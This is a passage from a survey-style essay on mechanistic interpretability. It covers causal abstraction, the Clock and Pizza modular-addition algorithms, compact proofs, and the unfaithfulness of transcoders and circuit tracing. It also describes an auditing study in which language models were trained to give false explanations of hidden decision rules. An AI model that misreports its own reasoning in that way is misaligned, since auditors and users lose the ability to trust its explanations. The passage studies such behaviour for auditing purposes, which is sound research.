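Other papers reject the choice between two categories. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) treats mechanistic interpretability as a separate field but adds that the categories overlap, since researchers can use one technique for different purposes. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) places it in the middle of a spectrum. The paper considers the field's aim sound but notes that current methods only approximate faithfulness, which a model's structure could enforce. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts mechanistic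 methods under a separate heading from "Representation Probing and Related Post-hoc Analyses".

### Four conditions for a third category

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the most developed case for treating mechanistic interpretability as separate from post-hoc explanation. They say that post-hoc methods produce explanations that seem to correlate with a model's behaviour, while mechanistic interpretability tries to uncover an explanation already present in the trained network. They define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions.

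The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it explains the neural network and not the software around it. A language model only computes probabilities for the next token. A chatbot also contains code that picks a token, and perhaps tools such as a search engine. Explaining a chatbot's answer from its written reasoning would be system-level.

The explanation must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions must exist. Saying that a pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it describes a chain of causes, but the explanation isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example from machine learning is an account that uses a hypothesised quantity, the "efficiency" of circuits, to explain how networks learn.

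The explanation must be causal-mechanistic, meaning it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "Metal rods expand when heated" is true, but it doesn't explain how a rod expands. To meet the condition, an explanation could describe how the atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart. Correlations fail this condition, and so do explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". Claiming that an attention head is "for" copying names would therefore not be enough without an account of how it copies them.

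Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could show it to be wrong. Olah and colleagues' account of the curve detector is falsifiable, because weights set by hand to follow their description might have failed to detect curves. The claim "this neuron responds to important words" probably isn't, unless somebody says beforehand which words are important.

The ontic condition is the hardest to check because nobody can observe a feature directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument philosophers use about electrons. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions on its features have the expected effects, it would be close to a miracle if the explanation were badly wrong. They concede that the statistical tests researchers run may be much too weak to support this conclusion.

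The definition cleanly separates mechanistic explanations from LIME, but partly because it covers only good explanations, those that refer to real features and have no causal gaps. Few published explanations would meet these conditions. Even the curve circuit had a gap, since it contained many small weights that Olah and colleagues could not account for. So a researcher who wants to defend a particular circuit against Rudin must show that it meets the conditions, not just that it belongs to mechanistic interpretability. The definition is much more useful as a statement of what the field is trying to do.

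### Five hard cases

A decision tree is the simplest test of the timing meaning of "post-hoc". A defendant who checks a short tree, or Rudin's three-rule list, reads it after training. If that made her reading objectionably post-hoc, every interpretable model would have the same problem. Rudin and colleagues would reply that she isn't producing an explanation, because the tree already shows which variables it uses and how. That is true of a short tree, but if an analyst summarises a tree with a million endpoints as "mostly about age", the summary is post-hoc in the outputs-only sense, although the model is a tree.

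Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads, which work independently of one another. Researchers often ablate a head by setting its output to zero or to its average value, then measure how much worse the network performs. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment in which Paul Michel and colleagues did this for the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little.

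Ablation uses the original network and gives causal evidence, so premise 1 does not apply. On its own, however, it shows that a head matters without showing what the head computes, much as a saliency map shows which pixels matter without showing what the network does with them. Ablation can also miss important heads when two do the same job, because removing either one may have little effect even if removing both greatly reduces performance. Testing every pair of BERT's heads would take 10,296 experiments, compared with 144 for testing each head alone.

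A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. The probe is a separate model, but it doesn't approximate the network, because it predicts that property rather than the network's output. Suppose a probe could tell from an X-ray network's activations whether the word "portable" was in the image. This would show that the activations contain that information, but the network might not use it.

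Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes only the first. To test for use, a researcher could remove the information about "portable" and see whether the network's diagnoses got worse. To test for misrepresentation, she could insert activations from a "portable" image into the processing of another image and see whether the network treated that image as portable too. With these interventions, the same probe becomes part of a mechanistic account.

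Premise 1 applies most clearly to a sparse autoencoder, because it is a separate model whose version of the activations differs from the original. But Rudin's dilemma works differently here. A perfect copy of COMPAS would make COMPAS unnecessary, whereas a perfect sparse autoencoder would only rewrite one layer's activations, and the rest of the network would still have to produce the answer. The difference between the real activations and the autoencoder's version may still contain something that matters, but researchers can measure whether it does. The features may also not be the network's own. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder assume that features are sparse and correspond to directions, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that the results depend on this assumption.

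Some interpretability tools operate during training. Chen and colleagues' concept whitening replaces one layer of an image classifier with a module that centres the activations and removes the correlations between them. The module then rotates the activations so that pictures of a chosen concept score highly along a chosen axis. The rotation keeps the activations uncorrelated, so the axes stay separate. Chen and colleagues could add the module to an already trained network with one more pass through the training data and no meaningful loss of accuracy. They consider the result closer to an inherently interpretable model, though they say it gives only some insight into the network, not a full explanation.

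It is hard to say whether this happens before or after training, and it doesn't seem to matter much. In the early layers, the axis for "aeroplane" responded to white or silver objects on a blue background. Researchers had chosen the axis and its name, but they still had to examine the network afterwards to learn what the axis represented. Kadem and Zheng also describe a method by Elena Voita and colleagues that learns during training which heads a network can do without. It produces a list of important heads, but we learn no more about what those heads compute than we would from ablation.

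The table compares these cases with LIME and saliency maps.

| Case | After training? | Separate approximating model? | Outputs only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saliency map | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reading a short decision tree | Yes | No | No |
| Ablating a head | Yes | No | Largely: shows that a head matters, not what it does |
| Linear probe | Yes | No: separate, but predicts a property | Doesn't explain outputs at all without an intervention |
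| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Yes, of the activations | No, but gives features without the steps between them |
| Concept whitening | Partly | No | No, but explains only part of the computation |

### What follows from the label

Mechanistic interpretability is usually post-hoc in the sense that it analyzes a network after training, so researchers can't assume the network has a readable structure. If their method uses a separate model, they also have to measure how far that model departs from the network. If the method only identifies important parts, it has not yet explained how the network works.

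Calling an account post-hoc does not show that it is false. Rudin would count a network as interpretable if someone had explained it completely and readably, so it should not matter that the explanation came after training. But the explanation would have to be short enough for people to follow, and a faithful description of millions of features would not meet the human-scale standard of Moshkovitz and colleagues. A hospital with a correct account of one circuit in Mirai has some reliable knowledge about part of the model, but the model as a whole is still a black box.

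## What full access to the weights makes possible

Rudin and colleagues had only the scores of COMPAS to work with. Researchers who have a network's weights can read every intermediate number, change any of them and run the network again. This gives mechanistic interpretability its best reply to premises 1 and 2. Researchers can test an account of the network's steps against what happens inside the network as well as against its outputs. If the account differs from the network somewhere, as premise 1 predicts, they can measure the difference and often trace it to a particular part of the network.

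### Testing the steps

Explanatory faithfulness concerns the steps by which a network produces its outputs, while behavioural faithfulness concerns only the outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness layer by layer. Suppose an explanation implies that layer $i$ has activations $s_i$, while the network's actual activations are $x_i$. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that $s_i$ is close to $x_i$ at every layer. The degree of faithfulness can therefore depend on the inputs. An account of how a network adds small numbers may be very faithful for those numbers without explaining how it adds large ones.

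A network may not use all the information it carries, so matching activations isn't quite enough, and researchers also intervene on the network. Ablation shows only how much the output depends on a part, but other interventions show more.

Activation patching replaces the activation of one part of a network with its activation on another input. Say a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs it on the first sentence and saves the activations. She then runs it on the second, but replaces the activation at one layer and one word with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Rome", the activation at that layer and word carries the information that determines the city. By repeating this for every layer and word, she can map where the information travels, but not what the network computes with it.

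An interchange intervention is a patch whose result the researcher predicts from a proposed algorithm. For example, she might suspect that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, storing their sum in a certain group of neurons, and then adding the third. To test this, she runs the network on 4, 5 and 9 and saves the activations of that group. Then she runs it on 1, 2 and 3 with the saved activations inserted. If she is right, the network should output (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If the group actually stores the sum of the last two numbers, the output should be 1 + (5 + 9) = 15. If it stores only the first number, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it does nothing, 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The network's ordinary outputs could not distinguish these hypotheses.

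Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this idea into a theory called causal abstraction. Let $N$ be the network, $A$ the proposed algorithm, and $Z$ the part of the network that is supposed to play the role of the variable $V$. Let $\tau$ translate the network's outputs into the algorithm's terms. In its simplest form, the condition is that for all inputs $b$ and $s$,

$$\tau\big(N_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b)\big) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$$

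The left side is the network's output on $b$ when $Z$ is set to the value it has on $s$. The right side is the algorithm's output after the corresponding change. The condition requires a change inside the network to have the effect that the algorithm predicts. If $s$ and $b$ are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the condition reduces to behavioural faithfulness, which only requires the usual outputs to agree.

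Researchers can rarely try every pair of inputs, so they report how often the prediction holds in a sample. Several explanations may also pass the same test.

### How a network adds modulo 113

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains almost completely how one small network works. The network is a single-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but kept failing on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

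The network represents each number as a set of angles, one for each of the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency $k$, one unit corresponds to a turn of $w_k = 360° \times k/113$. At frequency 14 a unit is 44.6°, so if we drop whole turns, 100 lies at 140.2° and 30 at 258.1°. These add up to 398.2°, which is the same as 38.2°, the angle for 17. The angles match because 17 is the remainder when 130 is divided by 113, and 113 units make a whole number of turns.

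What the network stores is the sine and cosine of each angle, and it combines them by an identity from school trigonometry, in which $\theta$ is the angle of the first number and $\varphi$ the angle of the second:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

In our example this is (−0.768)(−0.207) − (0.640)(−0.978) ≈ 0.79, the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine, about 0.62. In the last step, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which it can compute by multiplying the cosine and sine by fixed weights for each $c$ and adding the results. The right answer, 17, scores 1, and 18 scores 0.71.

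A single frequency would not reliably distinguish 17 from 25. Eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn, so 25 scores 0.998, just below 17's score of 1. At frequency 35, however, 25 scores −0.99. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 17 totals 5 and 25 totals about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the network does this. They broke the weight matrices down into waves. The matrix that turns numbers into activations had significant waves at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network mainly used five of these. The matrix that leads from the 512 neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

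They then checked whether the activations matched the identity, which requires the product of the cosines and the product of the sines to have equal and opposite coefficients. At frequency 41 the coefficients were 44.8 and −44.8, and at frequency 42 they were 64.6 and −68.5.

The results of the interventions were consistent with the weights. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When the researchers deleted the ten patterns from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than uniform guessing. When they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with the formulas fitted to those activations, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy stayed the same.

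Some simplifications improved the network, although an exact description ought to reproduce its imperfections too. Removing everything but the five frequencies from its output scores reduced the loss by 70%. The loss was already tiny, so this hardly matters for the answers, but it is a measurable difference between the description and the network. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the account describes what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other.

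Nanda and colleagues also looked for the five frequencies in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They found that the method had formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Accuracy then improved suddenly as training removed what was left of the memorised answers. Nobody could have seen the method forming from the accuracy figures. But as Barez and colleagues note, researchers usually derive measures like the frequency test from the finished mechanism and apply them in retrospect, so the measures would not have given a warning at the time.

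### The same answers by another method

The method that Nanda and colleagues found is called the Clock, because adding hours on a clock face works the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza. A standard transformer used the Clock, while a transformer with its attention fixed to weight the two numbers equally used the Pizza.

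The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4 o'clock, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The sum 7 + 9 also comes to 4, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls into.

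The method fails when the two numbers face each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre itself, which is on every line. For numbers that nearly face each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the network's scores are weak:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that face each other on one circle may not on another. The Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle and 91.4% with three. With all their circles, both the Pizza and Clock networks were always right.

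This is a very pure case of premise 2, because the two networks give the same answer to every question for different reasons. A user who saw only the answers could never tell them apart. Even without the weights, though, a user who saw the score of every candidate answer might notice the difference, since only the Pizza's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

However, someone who looks only at a network's scores can identify the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues found that the scores of a network with the Pizza design fitted the Clock formula better, with 98% of the variation explained against 86% for the Pizza formula. When they separated the neurons' contributions, they found that the main one followed the Pizza formula closely (99%, against 85% for the Clock). Weaker waves at twice the main frequencies compensated where the Pizza does badly, which made the total look like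 a Clock.

The reply to premise 2 is therefore sound for these networks, but researchers who have explained one network cannot assume that the next one works the same way, even if it performs the same task with perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues found hybrids of the two algorithms, and only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

### Proofs that understanding makes shorter

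An explanation can look convincing and still leave out something important. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, which is to use the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. Running the network on every possible input would always prove this without any understanding of how it works. Researchers who do understand how it works should be able to skip most of those runs.

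Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running one on all 16.8 million possible sequences takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. They found that the network uses a simple mechanism: it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and it copies whatever it attends to.

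Their first shortcut uses the way the network's parts combine. For example, in the sequence 9, 40, 12, 20, the largest number is 40 and the last is 20. Other sequences can keep that largest and last number while filling the remaining places from either 40, 20 and 9 or 40, 20 and 12. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original, so a proof only has to cover sequences of at most three different numbers. The proof also assumes that the numbers come in the worst possible order, since order hardly affects the mechanism. It took about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%.

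To shorten the proofs further, the researchers replaced parts of the network with simple descriptions and assumed the worst case for whatever the descriptions left out. With $2^{21}$ operations they could guarantee 70.2%. Some other short proofs guaranteed about 30%, and a few almost nothing. Among proofs of the same length, those whose descriptions were closer to the network gave better guarantees. The method thus quantifies premise 1, because every mismatch between explanation and network lowers the guarantee.

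The approach failed when many small errors had to be bounded together. In the table of attention scores, the strongest pattern, the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. But this table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. This gave a bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious obstacle in networks with many layers.

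Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the test to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams about how small networks combine rearrangements of a set of objects. They turned one team's explanation into a proof for networks that rearrange five objects, but it could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks. They got no useful guarantee from the other team's explanation either. Their own fuller explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in a third of the time that checking every input takes. They found that many of the networks for which it failed did not work as the explanation required.

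The explanation that yielded no guarantee had done reasonably well when its proponents tested it with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network where the explanation could not be correct, and the results again favored it. They conclude that failing an intervention is strong evidence against an explanation, whereas passing one is weaker evidence for it. A proof with a good guarantee, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation, but a poor guarantee might only mean that the proof was too pessimistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adds that the proofs test an explanation's simplicity as well as its accuracy, whereas interventions do not test simplicity.

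Yip and colleagues used the same standard when they analyzed the neurons of the Pizza networks. They found that each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the sum approximates an integral proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The approximation's actual error is 3 to 5%, but they could only prove that it is less than 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency.

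Later work has not removed this obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a network trained to rewrite the activations of many layers as one shared set of features. On small language models, it gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but none for a whole model. Other papers offer narrower guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention, such as which tokens receive most of it, that hold for every small change to one input. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) addresses explanations read from a trained imitation of the network, and gives a way to bound how far the imitation departs from the original near a given input.

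### Access without understanding

Access to the weights removes secrecy, but the network is still complex. Even the addition network has more than 200,000 weights, and they showed no obvious pattern until someone broke them down into waves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of a body. They borrow vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. We know a neural network's implementation perfectly, but we usually don't know its algorithm.

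The examples so far are also unusually favourable. Addition has a known mathematical structure and an exact standard of correctness, and the researchers could check every possible input. None of this is true of Mirai. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures are specific to small networks on one task.

Access to a network's weights may be useful even before anyone understands the network. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only question a system will miss faults they could find with its weights. With the weights, they can search much more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful outputs, or retrain the model slightly to bring out abilities it does not normally show, and neither method requires an account of how the network works.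 Casper and colleagues also hoped that auditors would examine the model's internals. This part of their case depends on whether the available tools add anything to what auditors can learn by questioning the model well.

### Finding planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested that. They trained 720 copies of a language model with two billion weights, each to make yes-or-no decisions by its own hidden rule. For example, one copy might decide whether to buy a car based on its year, price and colour. Every case had ten fields, and each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them.

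A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation that mentioned only irrelevant fields, and the rest learned no explanation. A language model acting as the investigator saw ten decisions by one of these models and had to work out the rule. A second language model then applied the investigator's rule to 90 new cases. In most versions of the test, the investigator received one further source of information, such as the output of an interpretability tool.

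The table gives the percentage of new decisions that each approach predicted correctly, where guessing would get about 50%.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
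| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No tool, but a search through possible trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they didn't, two tools helped by three to five percentage points, and the rest, including sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, made almost no difference. Both successful tools estimate how much each field affects the decision. One is essentially a saliency map for the fields of a form, and the other, relevance patching, is a more refined method of the same kind. So the tools that helped were the ones closest to the older techniques that mechanistic interpretability researchers wanted to set their field apart from.

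The gains look smaller still next to the last row of the table, which shows a simple program without access to the internals. The program collects decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a vote among them. When explanations were false, it did almost as well as the best internal tool. But it had the advantage of being built for a rule known to be a tree, and an auditor would not normally know that.

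Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues also investigated why most tools failed. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but 0.2% for one version of the sparse autoencoder method. In that version, the field's identity accounted for 33%. The tool was detecting that the input mentioned a colour or a price, which every case does, and not whether the model used it.

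The results are weaker evidence about reverse engineering in general. The investigator had to interpret one tool's output on ten cases straight away, whereas Nanda and colleagues studied a single network at length and tested their account with interventions. The accuracy figures also understate what relevance patching found. Without explanations, relevance patching raised the investigator's score for naming the right fields from about 62 to 78 out of 100, but a rule with the right fields and the wrong cut-off points still makes many wrong predictions. The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. It ran 78 experiments and gained one or two percentage points of accuracy over relevance patching, but did not find a new kind of internal evidence that worked.

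## When the explanation describes a replacement model

Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing made almost no difference in the search for planted rules. Both depend on a second model, as LIME does. Researchers could read the small addition networks directly, but for a large language model they usually train a more readable network to imitate part of the original and study that instead. Ladner and Althoff point out that researchers who report a neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge, or a circuit that compares two things, have often found it in the imitation, not in the model itself.

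Premises 1 and 2 therefore apply again. But unlike the reporters who modelled COMPAS from its scores, researchers still have the original network, so they can check where the replacement model differs from it and whether the two use the same steps to compute their outputs.

### What the imitations compute

Let $x$ be the activations of one layer for one token. A sparse autoencoder turns them into a much longer list of feature activations, $a$, and then turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

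$$a = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$s are tables of weights, the $b$s are constants, and $\phi$ is a function such as ReLU that leaves most features at zero. Each feature has its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$, so $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of the few active features.

A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and tries to produce that layer's output:

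$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(x)$$

The reconstruction error is whatever the imitation misses, which is $x - \hat{x}$ for the autoencoder and $\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}$ for the transcoder. Training minimises the squared size of this error plus a penalty on active features. More active features would usually reduce the error but make the result harder to read. Some of the error therefore comes from keeping the result readable, much as we would expect from premise 1.

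### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to show the steps by which a language model arrives at its next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied it to a small research model with 18 layers and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They began by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but can add to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The imitation of layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to $\ell$:

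$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = W^{1\to\ell}a^{1} + W^{2\to\ell}a^{2} + \dots + W^{\ell\to\ell}a^{\ell}$$

Language models often strengthen the same piece of information in layer after layer. Ordinary transcoders show this as a long chain of nearly identical features, while a cross-layer transcoder can show it as a single feature.

The small model's largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

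Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model that can run by itself. For the small model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. That is much worse than the 90% agreement in Rudin's example, but the test deliberately left out easy prompts, using only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up in the replacement model, because each layer works from the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

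Ameisen and colleagues wanted a closer match, so they built a *local* replacement model for each prompt they studied. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. They froze these patterns in the replacement model, along with some scaling factors. Then, at every layer and token, they added back the difference between the original's MLP output and the transcoder's version. With these corrections, the local model's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's.

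Freezing the attention patterns also makes the effect of one feature on another easy to calculate, since it is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. Ameisen and colleagues draw the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs as nodes in a graph, and the effects as arrows between them. The differences they added back appear as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in, because the method doesn't explain where the differences came from.

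A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has separate routes for the rough size of the sum and for its last digit, which together give 95. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size but taken the last digit from 9+9. Reversing the features for the final 9 instead produced 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers.

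### What the added error hides

Suppose that an MLP layer outputs the number 10, and that two features of a transcoder contribute 5 and 3.5, making 8.5. The error is 1.5, and adding it back gives

$$8.5 + 1.5 = 10$$

This match is guaranteed. It would be just as exact if the transcoder had output 2 and the error had been 8, so the local model's perfect agreement with the original is no evidence that its features are right.

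The correction also holds only for the prompt on which researchers measured it. If a change to the prompt switches off the first feature, the local model keeps the error at 1.5 and predicts 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. But if the missing 1.5 came from the same property of the input as the feature, the original model would output 3.5. An intervention would reveal this mistake, even though the two models' outputs matched perfectly before it.

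How much the error nodes leave unexplained depends on the prompt. For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the last word to the words before it, compared with 37% using ordinary transcoders. The rest began at error nodes. In another test, the model refused a request for malware disguised with erratic spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

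Freezing the attention patterns leaves a different gap in the explanation. In one example, a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, and the model correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph attributes this choice to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. The explanation is true but leaves out the interesting part, which is the fault premise 3 describes. Ameisen and colleagues write that this omission makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases, and that they concentrated on examples where it matters less.

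### A deep computation rewritten as a shallow one

A transcoder can have no error at all and still be wrong about the steps. Researchers have shown this with a toy network whose weights they set by hand, so that they knew how it worked. The network receives four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer compare the pairs:

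$$e = \max(0,\,a-b-1) \qquad f = \max(0,\,b-a-1)$$
$$g = \max(0,\,c-d-1) \qquad h = \max(0,\,d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. One neuron in the second layer combines the comparisons, and its output is 1 only if both pairs differ:

$$i = \max(0,\,e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Four first-layer features each activated for one of the four combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder had replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. Anyone who read its circuit would conclude that the comparisons play no part in the final answer, even though the network's answer depends entirely on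 them.

The training objective encourages this because it penalises active features. A feature that is already active can write to later layers with almost no added penalty, so a lookup in the first layer incurs a smaller penalty than a genuine second step.

This result has the same form as premise 2, but it goes further than the COMPAS case, where only the outputs matched. The transcoder also matches the network's internal activations, at both layers and on every possible input, so it would count as perfectly faithful by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's layer-by-layer measure. But it misrepresents how the activations of one layer produce those of the next.

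This matters because the transcoder's predictions about interventions are wrong. According to its circuit, changing $e$ after the first layer should leave $i$ as it was, but in the network it can turn a yes into a no.

The same fault is harder to demonstrate in a real language model, because nobody knows the true circuit. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders with matching training had similar numbers in every layer. With a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2, features in the first two layers contributed nearly all of the answer, while with ordinary transcoders the contributions grew steadily with depth. Different teams produced the two kinds of Gemma transcoder, so other differences in training may explain part of this contrast.

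Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in their own work. When a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders show features for Copenhagen activating one for Denmark, then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the reinforcement disappears from the graph. Its graphs are easier to read partly because their paths are shorter, averaging 2.3 steps on this prompt compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. If the original model does reinforce the answer this way, the paths are shorter partly because the graph leaves out real steps.

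### Rewording the input

Ladner and Althoff tested how stable the imitations are when the wording of a sentence changes. They listed the 20 most active features before and after the change, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. For sparse autoencoders and transcoders from five families of open models, replacing one word with a synonym left an average overlap of 0.37 to 0.79, or roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was 0.13 to 0.54, or about 5 to 14 features. Neither type of imitation was always more stable. GPT-2's transcoder was much more stable than its autoencoder, but the reverse was true for Gemma 2.

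They also used verification software to prove limits on the reconstruction error. For a transcoder, the software looks for the smallest number $\delta$ such that

$$\big|\,\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x)\,\big| \le \delta$$

for every component of the output and every $x$ in a region around the original sentence's activations. A search for bad inputs gives a figure that $\delta$ cannot be below, and the proof gives one that it need not exceed. In an early layer of GPT-2, the autoencoder's error was provably less than 1, but rewording a sentence changes the model's own activations by about that much. The error was larger in later layers. This was not just an effect of cautious proofs, because the search found larger actual errors there too. The guarantees cover one layer at a time, since the software cannot yet handle a whole language model.

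Ladner and Althoff then retrained one of GPT-2's autoencoders to keep its error small across the whole region. This reduced the proven limit on the error by about 90%, and the new autoencoder used far fewer features, 13.9 on average. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive every rewording in the region.

These overlap figures measure stability, not faithfulness. As Ladner and Althoff point out, an imitation whose features never changed would be perfectly stable and completely uninformative. A faithful imitation of an unstable model should change when the model does. The original model changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-word replacements, so some of the instability comes from that model. Some of the synonyms may also have changed the meaning. In Ladner and Althoff's example, rewording moved the top features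 from growing a pathogen to workplace culture, which are two senses of "culture". The results are a good reason not to assume that an interpretation of one sentence applies to a paraphrase, but we can't tell from them how much of the change the imitation caused.

### Checking the imitation against the original

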